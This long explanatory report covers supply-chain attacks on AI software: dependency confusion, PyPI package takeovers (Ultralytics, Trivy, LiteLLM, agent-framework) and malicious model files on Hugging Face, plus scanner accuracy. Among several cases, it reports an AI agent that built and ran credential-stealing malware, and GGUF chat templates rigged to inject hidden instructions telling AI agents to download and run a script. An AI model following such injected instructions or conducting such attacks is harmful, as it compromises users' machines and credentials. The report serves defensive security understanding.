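Stufft's proposal, *PEP 708*, aims to block impostors while still allowing legitimate merging. If an installer found the same name on two indexes, public or private, it would stop with an error unless the indexes indicated that both were the same project. The operator of an index could do this by marking a package as a copy or extension of one held elsewhere, which suits mirrors. Alternatively, the project's owner could list every index where the project appears, and the installer would accept the list only if all those indexes agreed on it. A stranger who registered fernhill-metrics on PyPI could not link it to Fernhill's package, because Fernhill's index would not confirm the connection.

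The table shows what each approach would do with the invented package, assuming that the private index comes first in the list.

| Where fernhill-metrics exists | pip's default | uv's default | Installer following PEP 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private index (1.4) and PyPI (9.0) | Installs 9.0 from PyPI | Installs 1.4 from the private index | Stops with an error |
| Private index only (1.4) | Installs 1.4 | Installs 1.4 | Installs 1.4 |
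| PyPI only (9.0) | Installs 9.0 | Installs 9.0 | Installs 9.0 |

An error is safer than a malicious package, but it would let a stranger stop Fernhill's staff from installing their own package by registering its name on PyPI. Stufft therefore recommends that installers also let users specify which index a package should come from.

Python's packaging community accepted the proposal provisionally and set three conditions for making it final. PyPI and at least one other index must implement it, and pip must support it, at first as an optional feature. The proposal was still provisional in February 2026, three years after Stufft wrote it.

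### Later cases in AI software

There appear to be no public reports of a later attack on AI software in which a public package displaced a private one of the same name. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a company that found such a package on its own network might not announce it.

The most similar later case is mlflow-ui, a package published by a model during a security test that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. It also exploited a name that nobody had registered on PyPI, but without a second index. It matches the last row of the table, where all three approaches install whatever PyPI offers.

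Reserving names helps in such cases only if someone thinks of the name first. *PEP 752*, another Python Enhancement Proposal, gives the example of Datadog, which makes monitoring software. When a new product comes out, people may reasonably expect Datadog to publish a package for monitoring it. Until it does, an attacker can publish one under the expected name, and Datadog cannot reserve every such name in advance.

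## How are genuine AI packages taken over?

In a takeover, existing users of a genuine package receive a malicious version as an update, through no mistake of their own. Checking a project's age, author and reputation catches many lookalike packages, but in a takeover those details are genuine.

PyPI calls malware added to an existing package "injected" malware, to distinguish it from the new projects that make up most malware on the index. Automated builds that fetch the newest version on every run may install the malicious release within minutes.

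For Ultralytics, LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework, investigators found the malicious code in the PyPI files but not in the main code on GitHub, so reading the GitHub source before installing would not have revealed it.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

On 4 December 2024, a malicious version of ultralytics, a popular library for analysing images with AI models, appeared on PyPI. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* describes how version 8.3.41 ran XMRig, a program that used the processing power of users' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

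The attacker got into the Ultralytics project through its build pipeline on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. Schneier, in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, attributes the break-in to a script injection weakness that had already been reported. In a script injection, a pipeline takes text that an outsider controls, such as the title of a proposed change, and runs part of it as a command.

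PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker next tampered with the build cache, where pipelines keep files from earlier runs so that later runs finish faster. The pipeline then put malicious code into the release it was building. Code review could not have caught this, because cached files are not part of the source code.

Users discovered the attack. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that some noticed a difference between the code on GitHub and the code on PyPI, while another complained of a processor running at 100%. Mining software is easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy. Code that copied a few files to steal passwords and then stopped might have gone unnoticed for longer.

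The first clean-up of the Ultralytics package failed. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed, and it was also malicious.

Investigators could work out how the attacker had published these two versions because Ultralytics used trusted publishing. Its pipeline attached provenance attestations, signed statements of where and how a file was built, to its releases. Both malicious versions had attestations, so they had come through the project's real pipeline. Either someone had changed the source code, or the malicious code had entered during the build.

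On 7 December the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had no attestations and matched nothing in the source repository. PyPI concluded that the attacker had uploaded them directly with an old publishing token. Nobody had revoked the token, which was still available to the pipeline and was possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. Gooding also blames the failure to replace tokens that the attacker had already obtained.

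Ultralytics had therefore adopted trusted publishing, the safer method, but had left the older token method available. PyPI allows projects to use both because some build services do not support trusted publishing. After the attack, PyPI opened a proposal to deal with tokens that go unused while a project keeps releasing through trusted publishing, since those tokens are probably no longer needed.

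PyPI removed all four versions. It advises any project in this position to replace every long-lived credential, on the assumption that the attacker has copied them all.

### The break-in at Trivy

The takeover of LiteLLM, the AI gateway, began about a month earlier with the Trivy project, an open source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines.

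Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the company's own timeline. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured part of Trivy's GitHub pipeline and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, cancelling the old ones, but it missed some, so the attackers still had working access.

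The order in which the team replaced its credentials may also have mattered. According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced by the security company Mondoo, the team did not cancel all the old credentials at once, and the rotation took a few days. The record says that an attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new credentials as the team created them. Microsoft (2026) also traces the attack to an earlier incident that the team had not fully cleaned up.

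On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with two components that GitHub pipelines use to install and run the scanner. Projects usually refer to such components by a version label, and the attackers pointed 76 of the 77 labels on one component, and all seven on the other, to malicious code.

Pipelines that had used the same label for years therefore began to run malicious code, even though their owners had changed nothing. The code stole credentials and then let the real scan run as usual, so the user saw normal results. Aqua Security recommends that projects use a full commit hash instead of a label.

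Aqua says it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC that evening, some three hours after it began. But it also lists version 0.69.4 as available until 21:42, and one of the altered components as available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions as Docker images (ready-to-run copies of a program) and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua concluded that they had regained access after the first containment.

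The company hired the incident response firm Sygnia, revoked credentials across its open source projects and began moving away from long-lived tokens. It found no sign that its commercial products, which it builds separately, using a delayed copy of Trivy, were affected.

Robert, a blogger who followed the case, noted that Aqua had not explained how many credentials it missed or why. No outside auditor had published a check of the commercial products. Robert also argued that a botched rotation is worse than none, because for 18 days people believed that Aqua had dealt with the problem. That probably goes too far, since a partial rotation still takes some credentials away from the attacker, but the announcement of 1 March did give Trivy's users less reason to be careful.

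### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. In the company's own explanation, *Security Townhall Updates*, its two most senior executives name three weaknesses that together let attackers use the scan for theft (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so a tool in one step could reach credentials meant for another. The credentials for publishing releases, including the one for PyPI, were long-lived and stored in environment variables. The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it installed the newest release, which was malicious. That release ran during the scan and could read the environment variables.

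The scanner only had to read the code it was checking and did not need a publishing token. A pipeline that separated scanning from publishing would not have exposed one.

Legit Security's *When Your Scanner Becomes the Weapon* quotes Dholakia as saying that the token "got sent to Trivy, where attackers got ahold of it." Legit Security says the theft happened on GitHub Actions, but Dholakia and Jaff, who are in a better position to know, say everything ran on a different service, CircleCI, at the time.

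On 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and then 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they bypassed the company's pipeline and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. The notice also says they may have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, but PyPI's report and the executives' explanation both point to a stolen credential.

The attackers altered the file that runs the gateway in both LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, and added a start-up file in 1.82.8. Someone who used LiteLLM only as a library might have avoided the malicious code in 1.82.7 if their program never loaded the gateway. In 1.82.8, starting Python again in the same environment was enough to run the malicious code.

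The code sent the stolen credentials to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, so someone reading a log of network connections could easily have mistaken it for a real one.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM. The company warned that other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, might have installed it as a transitive dependency. Its official Docker image was safe because the company pins the versions of everything inside it. People who installed LiteLLM directly from GitHub were also safe because the attackers had not changed the code there.

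PyPI received 13 reports about the release through the malware report button on its site. It quarantined the project the same day, and by 16:00 UTC PyPI and the LiteLLM team had deleted both versions.

LiteLLM responded by replacing or deleting every credential that might have leaked, including those for PyPI, GitHub and Docker, and it stopped publishing releases. It also removed about 6,000 old branches (side copies of its code) that an attacker could have misused. Staff compared releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code and found them clean, and the company hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline with separate environments.

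Dholakia and Jaff also planned to replace the long-lived PyPI credential with trusted publishing, and the company has since done so. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed, however, that attackers compromised the release pipeline in October 2026 and published another malicious version.

### How one theft leads to the next

The attackers used a token to take over Trivy, and the takeover gave them more tokens, some of which could be used to publish other software. PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as it yields new credentials.

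PyPI also traces the takeover of telnyx, a Python library from the communications company Telnyx, to Trivy. PyPI does not say whether Telnyx ran the scanner itself or lost its token some other way, such as on a machine that had installed the malicious LiteLLM. PyPI's automated system quarantined telnyx after reports from trusted security researchers, and the project has since adopted trusted publishing.

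The attacks spread beyond Python. Aqua Security warned that attackers were using stolen publishing tokens to spread malware through npm. Robert describes this malware, CanisterWorm, as a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Aqua also listed a parallel compromise of a GitHub component for KICS, another security scanner.

Scanners suit this kind of attack because they run inside the pipelines of many other projects. An attacker is much more likely to find a publishing token through a tool that runs during other people's releases than through an ordinary library, which gives access to whatever its users happen to keep on their machines.

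Any one of three measures, all available before the attack, could have interrupted it without anyone having to recognise the malicious code. If Trivy's team had cancelled every credential on 1 March, the attackers would have lost the access they used on 19 March. If LiteLLM had kept to a fixed version of Trivy, its pipeline would not have picked up the malicious release. If the scanner had run without access to the publishing credentials, it could not have passed them on.

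### What is known about TeamPCP

Many reports attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to a group called TeamPCP. The group has a record of breaking into badly configured cloud systems, including control panels for Ray, a program that spreads machine learning work across many computers. Aqua Security links it to earlier data theft, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining campaigns.

The most direct evidence is a comment inside the malicious Trivy code, which calls the program the "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua acknowledges that the comment may be a false flag, planted to shift the blame. But it called the attribution plausible because the code also resembled TeamPCP's earlier tools, looked for the same kinds of valuables and used the same type of hosting.

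Others have made the attribution more firmly. Legit Security says TeamPCP used LiteLLM's stolen token, and Robert reads Aqua's post as a formal attribution. PyPI's report on LiteLLM and telnyx does not name a group, and neither do Dholakia and Jaff.

The evidence that attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy is stronger than the evidence of who they were. LiteLLM knows which tools its pipeline ran and which credentials they could reach, and PyPI reached the same conclusion about the token. LiteLLM still described this route as its present understanding while the investigation continued. The same people may have carried out every step, or one group may have sold or passed stolen credentials to another, but the defences would be the same in both cases.

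### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open source toolkit for building AI agents. The PyPI package agent-framework contains little code and mainly installs the framework's other packages. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework 33 minutes apart.

Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the company's scanner flagged it 22 minutes later. PyPI soon stopped offering it, but at 21:08 the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which contained the same malicious code under different file names. SafeDep flagged 1.26.2 within four minutes, and it soon disappeared from PyPI too.

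The attacker could still publish after the first version was removed. Read (2026) points out in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the security company Wiz, that anyone who searched their machines only for the file names from 1.26.1 would have missed 1.26.2, which used new ones.

Both versions ran their code through a start-up file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had. The code took environment variables, files with stored passwords, and tokens for Hugging Face, GitHub and Microsoft's Azure cloud. It also requested new access tokens from the cloud services the machine could reach, so attackers could gain access even through a pipeline that stores no long-lived credentials.

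KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports JFrog's finding that one type of token request in the attack was faulty and would have failed. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that stores a limited number of messages. Read confirmed that the service had captured at most 50, though a single message could contain working credentials for an organisation's cloud, pipelines and packages.

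Nobody has publicly established how the attacker gained publishing access. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source distribution, along with a core package with the same version number. The malicious releases had only a wheel and no matching core package, and the source repository had no record of version 1.26.1. Read took this as a sign that someone had built that version outside the normal process and uploaded it directly.

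These differences are visible in hindsight, but an installer does not check for them. Applications kept working because the malicious versions still used the genuine core package. Signatures would not have helped users identify the malicious versions, because the genuine version 1.26.0 also lacked a provenance attestation.

SafeDep found that PyPI listed two maintainers for the project, Microsoft and an account that had joined PyPI on the day of the attack. The timing suggests that the new account uploaded the malicious versions, but PyPI does not publish who uploads a file, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft has released the log that would show whether it did. If it did, someone must have given the account access, and nobody has explained how.

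The account could also publish new releases of five related packages, and still could on 18 November. Installing agent-framework installs four of them too. Version 1.26.0 requires an exact version of the core package but allows any release of those four below version 2.0. Even a user who requested exactly 1.26.0 could therefore have received a new malicious release of one of the four. SafeDep found no new releases of any of the five since the account had joined, so the risk had not led to a second attack.

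Microsoft published its main account of the attack eight days later. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) confirmed that someone had uploaded both versions without authorisation, that the malicious code was not in the repository, and that the framework's other Python packages were unaffected. The repository was still offline, with no date for its return. Taylor did not explain how the attacker got in or mention the new maintainer account.

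KBY Technologies reports that the news site The Register suspected that someone had broken into an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. No one else has confirmed this.

Taylor told anyone who had installed either version to treat the whole machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild it from a clean copy. Going back to the older version on the same machine was not enough. Uninstalling with pip was also risky, because pip is a Python program and running it would have started the malicious code again.

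Copies also remained in private mirrors, caches and container images after the deletion from PyPI. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes automated builds as the most exposed, because a build that installed the package while the malicious version was available ran the malicious code with all of the build's access.

Earlier in the year, attackers had used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask. SafeDep found that the two attacks shared neither code nor infrastructure, and Read had not linked them either. Two takeovers within six months may be a coincidence, or they may reflect how hard it is for a large company to keep track of who can release each of its many packages.

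### Entry points

The table lists the malicious releases by the way the attacker got in.

| Release | Entry point | What the attacker used to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Script injection in the build pipeline, then a tampered build cache | The project's own pipeline, through trusted publishing |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | An old credential that nobody had revoked | A long-lived PyPI token |
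| Trivy 0.69.4 | Access left over from an incomplete credential rotation | Trivy's own release automation |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A malicious Trivy release in the build pipeline | A long-lived PyPI token |
| telnyx | A token exposure that PyPI traces to Trivy | A PyPI token |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Unknown | Unconfirmed, possibly a maintainer account created that day |

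## Why can loading a model file run code, and what has been found on model hubs?

Many model files contain instructions that Python carries out as soon as a program loads the file. People who install a package know that they are running someone else's code, but a model file looks more like data because it consists mostly of numbers.

### How pickle rebuilds objects

Pickle stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of software that reads pickle files, treats each list as a small program.

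To load the file, Python follows its instructions in order. Most of them create simple values, such as numbers and text, and put them on a pile called the stack. Others import a function or class by name from the Python modules on the machine and call it with values from the stack. When the instructions end, the program receives the object on top of the stack.

Pickle allows function calls because many objects are too complex to rebuild from simple values. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The library's author tells pickle which function reads that file. When someone saves a model, Python writes the names of the function and the file into the pickle instructions. When someone loads the model, Python calls the function to read the weights.

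Python does not check whether the function named in the file has anything to do with the model, so the person who made the file could have named one that runs commands on the computer. This is a known property of the pickle format. Public warnings go back to 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues, and Hugging Face states in its documentation that pickle files can run arbitrary code. Loading a stranger's pickle file therefore takes as much trust as running a program the stranger wrote.

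Code in a model file can run even if loading fails with an error message. ReversingLabs points out that Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking the rest of the file.

### Which model files contain pickle

PyTorch's zipped pickle files usually end in .pt, .pth or .bin. Several other Python tools for saving models, such as joblib, dill and cloudpickle, are variants of pickle. People often use them to save models built with scikit-learn, a library for simpler statistical models. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 model formats and classed all those named here as open to code injection.

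*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also finds pickle in some files from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, and in the saved models of NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit, which are archives containing a pickle-based file. A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether it uses pickle. The researchers tested 1,266 files whose extensions suggested pickle and which had no scan result on Hugging Face, and 580 of them did not need pickle to load.

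Some formats can run code without using pickle. Models made with Keras, another machine learning framework, can contain Lambda layers, which store Python code written by the model's author. TensorFlow models can include operations that read and write files. Zhao and colleagues classed both formats as partly vulnerable.

They found no known way to inject code into safetensors, ONNX (a format for moving models between frameworks) or GGUF, which people use to run language models on their own computers. By March 2025, however, JFrog (2025) had warned that a GGUF model could run code when a user generated output with it.

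### Code that comes with a model or dataset

Some models use an architecture that Hugging Face's Transformers library does not include, so their publishers add Python files that define it. Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on an option named trust_remote_code. Because the code is separate from the weights, a repository can hold harmless safetensors weights alongside a malicious Python file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code of this kind on five model hubs.

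In November 2026, JFrog discovered an attack that used custom code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how a new account published a fake version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, on 24 November. The fake model's settings file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded the model with custom code allowed would have run them before the program read any weights.

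The code stole credentials and sent them back to Hugging Face, starting with those on the machine that had uploaded it. The stolen data showed that an AI agent was running the attack, and exposed the agent's model API key and a database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

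Datasets can contain code too. A dataset in an unusual format may need a loading script, a Python file that converts the raw data into a usable form. In 2024 Hugging Face's tools ran this script by default whenever someone loaded the dataset. Zhao and colleagues found scripts in 6,578 of the 176,386 datasets they examined, and nine of the scripts were malicious. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Another sent a description of the computer and its running programs to an outside server. At the time, Hugging Face planned to run loading scripts only with the user's explicit permission.

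A model can also fetch another model, which then acts like a transitive dependency. JFrog describes a model on Hugging Face that downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model from the same hub.

### The surveys of 2024

In February 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* disclosed about one hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. The company scanned new uploads several times a day and counted only models with "real, harmful payloads". Most were PyTorch models, and Keras models were the next most common.

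According to the same article, though, most payloads that look malicious come from researchers or people seeking bug bounties. In one example, loading the model only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog removed false positives from its count but did not state how many of the hundred were tests.

The most alarming model gave full control of any machine that loaded it to a remote server, whose address belonged to a South Korean research network. Another account, star23, then published similar models, one of which had a warning on its page not to download it. JFrog concluded that the publishers might be researchers, but criticised them for releasing working code that connected to a real address. Users reported a third model as dangerous, and JFrog thought they were its victims. To find out what the publishers wanted, JFrog let one of their servers connect to a decoy machine that held fake secrets.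 The server sent no commands before the connection closed a day later.

Zhao and colleagues examined a much larger set of models, running their tool, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face held by the Chinese financial company Ant Group. MalHug extracts code from model files and dataset scripts without running it, then looks for harmful combinations of operations, such as reading sensitive information and sending it over the network. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of the 91, 76 used pickle or a variant of it, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

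Researchers then sorted the finds by hand and classed some as proofs of concept, meaning harmless demonstrations that an attack would work. The total of 91 includes these. Zhao and colleagues also describe ten models by star23, so adding their count to JFrog's would probably count some models twice.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two more models that would have given an outsider control of the user's machine. It had reported them on 20 January to Hugging Face, which removed them in less than 24 hours. Neither copied the name of a popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like tests of a new technique than a campaign against users.

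### Why the number of flagged models is so much higher

Protect AI scans Hugging Face's public files in partnership with the hub. According to its *4M Models Scanned*, the company had checked 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is more than 500 times as many models as Zhao and colleagues counted.

The difference comes mostly from what Protect AI counts. It flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a reasonable rule for a cautious company deciding which models to allow on its machines, but it doesn't give a count of malware. Many of the flagged models presumably run code only because their creators used a flexible format.

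In March 2025, JFrog examined all the models that Hugging Face marked as "unsafe" because of their pickle content and found that more than 96% were false positives. Scanners had often flagged getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can misuse it, but many image-recognition models use it legitimately. At least 28,000 other models carried the milder label "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had an interest in showing that the existing ones were inaccurate.

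Independent evidence points the same way. Zhao and colleagues found 4,231 uses of getattr in models and dataset scripts, and none was malicious.

### What researchers found in 2026

Two research teams in 2026 ran models and monitored what they did. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) recorded how harmless models behave when a framework loads or uses them, then treated any other action as suspect, such as contacting a remote server while loading from a local file. The researchers collected 88,789 models from Hugging Face and ran 77,974 of them. The rest could not run because they needed software that was missing. The researchers checked by hand that the models their system flagged as malicious did behave maliciously.

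In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) checked 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, Kaggle and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Counting a model as malicious only if it did something harmful when it ran, they found 41, all on Hugging Face. They describe only two of these as real-world malware and do not state who made the other 39, but many were probably tests. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models, including two cases of real malware.

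These counts are probably too low. Ali and Case also ran other developers' scanners on a sample of 10,000 models. Together those scanners flagged 565 models, and manual checks confirmed eight of them as malicious. Ali and Case's own system had missed three of the eight. The comparison also supports JFrog's point about false alarms, since nearly 99% of the flagged models were harmless.

A third search found malware in GGUF, a format that many people considered safe. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan on 26 November of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. The total of five covers only those files, so it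 does not conflict with the higher counts from other surveys.

The table compares what each survey counted.

| Survey | What it examined | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, 2024 | New uploads to Hugging Face, total not given | About 100 models | Harmful code, with an unknown number of researchers' tests |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 models | Malicious code, including proofs of concept |
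| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | Anything unsafe or suspicious, whatever its purpose |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 145,000 models | 41 models | Harmful behaviour, including two cases of real malware |
| Ali and Case, to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 models | Harmful behaviour, including two cases of real malware |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | GGUF files in all public repositories | 5 models | Malware from two attackers |

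Ali and Case's first scan covered 145,000 models, 105,000 of them from Hugging Face, and their second covered only Hugging Face models. Roughly one in 2,600 Hugging Face models behaved maliciously in the first scan, and one in 2,100 in the second. Real malware was far rarer, with four cases among about 329,000 models, or about one in 80,000. These are shares of uploads, not downloads, and most people download well-known models from established publishers. The risk to someone who tries an obscure model from a new account is higher than the average suggests.

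### The real malware

The four models that Ali and Case identified were all disguised as something useful. One, presented as a version of Alibaba's language model Qwen2, gave an attacker control of the machine. The file was only about 10 kilobytes, while a genuine copy would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before the researchers found it. Another, presented as a small add-on for adapting a model, sent the machine's environment variables and list of user accounts to outside servers.

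A third, disguised as a small language model called MiniLM, already had 126 downloads when the researchers found it less than an hour after its upload, though many were probably automatic. The last was a fake Llama model that searched the command history for credentials. Hugging Face disabled it after the researchers reported it.

Fake copies of Qwen2 on Hugging Face have also been used to mine cryptocurrency. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the company Pluto Security found them. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

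The malicious GGUF models worked through their chat templates and did not need to run code when they loaded. A chat template is a short set of rules, included in the GGUF file, for turning a conversation into the text the model reads. The attackers changed the template so that it secretly added their own instructions. In one campaign, the model's responses prompted users to run a command that started a Windows remote control program hidden in the model file. In the other, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the template to add instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

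Both attacks depended on a person or an agent following the instruction, and the hidden program ran only on Windows. Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads of the five models and noted that the number of people affected could be lower, so the evidence does not support the article's title, which refers to more than 2,400 victims. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but Faisal reported on 28 November that one copy was still available on Ollama, another service for sharing models.

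Models in other formats have chat templates too, usually in a separate file. Düzgün warns that this part of the method could therefore work with safetensors models.

Hubs also host malicious pages unrelated to models. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that promised video game cheats and led visitors to software that steals their information. Counting these pages as malicious uploads would add thousands to the total from this one campaign, even though none of them threatened practitioners who were loading models.

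### How many popular models still use pickle

The latest measurement, by Qin and colleagues, covers 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained at least one file that needs pickle to load. Their publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

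An earlier study, published by Kellas and colleagues in March 2025, found a much higher share. Of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, 44.9% contained pickle files, and 21% had models only in pickle format. Monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle were rising and had passed 2.1 billion.

The figures of 44.9% and 9.3% for pickle use, from a little over a year apart, are not directly comparable. Kellas and colleagues counted all popular repositories, old and new, while Qin and colleagues counted only recent ones. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle by file endings, which can overstate its use, whereas Qin and colleagues relied on scan results and their own tests.

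New models have probably moved away from pickle, but older ones stay popular for years. Both headline figures also include repositories that offer pickle alongside a safer format, and Transformers loads the safetensors version when there is one. The 21% is therefore the better estimate of how many popular models were available only in pickle format in early 2025. No one appears to have published an equivalent figure for all popular models since.

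## Do scanners, restricted loading and safer formats solve the model file problem?

Defenders can scan a pickle file before loading it, restrict what it can do during loading, or switch to a format that cannot run code, such as Safetensors. In published tests, scanners missed some malicious files and raised many false alarms, while restricted loaders stopped every malicious file but refused many harmless ones. Safetensors removes the problem from the weights file itself, but only for models whose publishers use it.

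### How a scanner judges a file

A pickle file normally contains the names of the functions Python should import when loading it. A scanner can therefore read the file's instructions without running them and check those names against a list. Some scanners use a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, such as those that run system commands, and flag any file that names one. Others use an allowlist of functions known to be harmless and flag any file that names a function not on it. Qin and colleagues tested three common scanners. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs, combines the two.

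A scanner's denylist is always incomplete. A computer set up for machine learning has many thousands of Python functions installed, and every new package adds more. The scanner's developers have to list every function that could do harm, including those that do so only by calling another function. An attacker needs to find just one they missed. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a ReversingLabs researcher calls such lists "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on 84 files they had classed as malicious, it missed nine, five of which used functions that were not on its list.

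Adding more functions to a blocklist produces more false alarms, because harmless models also use functions that attackers misuse, such as getattr. Allowlists produce even more. Fickling's default allowlist permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, while ordinary models also call functions from machine learning libraries.

Qin and colleagues measured these errors on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the harmless models but missed 8.4% of the malicious ones. PickleScan missed no malicious models but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models, so its alarms are almost meaningless, and it still missed 1.2% of the malicious ones. These rates cover only the files that each scanner could analyse, and ModelScan failed on about a fifth of the collection.

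PickleScan did worse at detection when Ali and Case ran it on the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled, missing five of the 84 malicious files. It also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 16 of 252 harmless models (6.3%). The choice of models probably explains much of the difference in false alarms, since Qin and colleagues included many files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had labelled unsafe. Both collections contain only attacks that researchers already knew about or had built themselves, so neither shows how well a scanner would detect new ones.

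Qin and colleagues also built a scanner, DITTO, that considers how a file would use each function. It works through the file's instructions without executing the risky ones and records what would happen. A language model then judges whether the record fits normal model loading. On the researchers' own collection, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and flagged an average of seven harmless ones per run. It took about four seconds per model, compared with a fifth of a second for the older scanners.

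DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 malicious files, which the researchers describe as obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in a malicious file to mislead the language model. The researchers tried this in a preliminary test, and DITTO still detected the attack, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

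Ali and Case's own system, which runs each model and monitors it, raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Because it runs files that may be malicious, it is safe to use only on an isolated machine.

### What Hugging Face scans and shows to users

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time someone uploads a change. One of its scanners is ClamAV, an open source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, so the company added a separate scan that lists the functions each pickle file imports. The website shows this list beside the file and highlights suspicious imports. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

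Hugging Face also shows results from Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners. Its *Third-party scanner* page says that JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, because code in a model file is not always malicious.

A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, which can take a few minutes, or the scan may have failed. Someone who downloads a model right after it is uploaded may therefore see no warning, even if one appears later.

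When the scanners disagree, the site shows the most severe label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that this makes false alarms more common. For instance, JFrog's scanner labelled harmless Keras models as unsafe because they contained Lambda layers, and that became the overall label. The study also found a more dangerous error, in which the site labelled malicious test files "Safe" although none of the scanners supported their format. Users could not tell from the label that the contents had not been checked.

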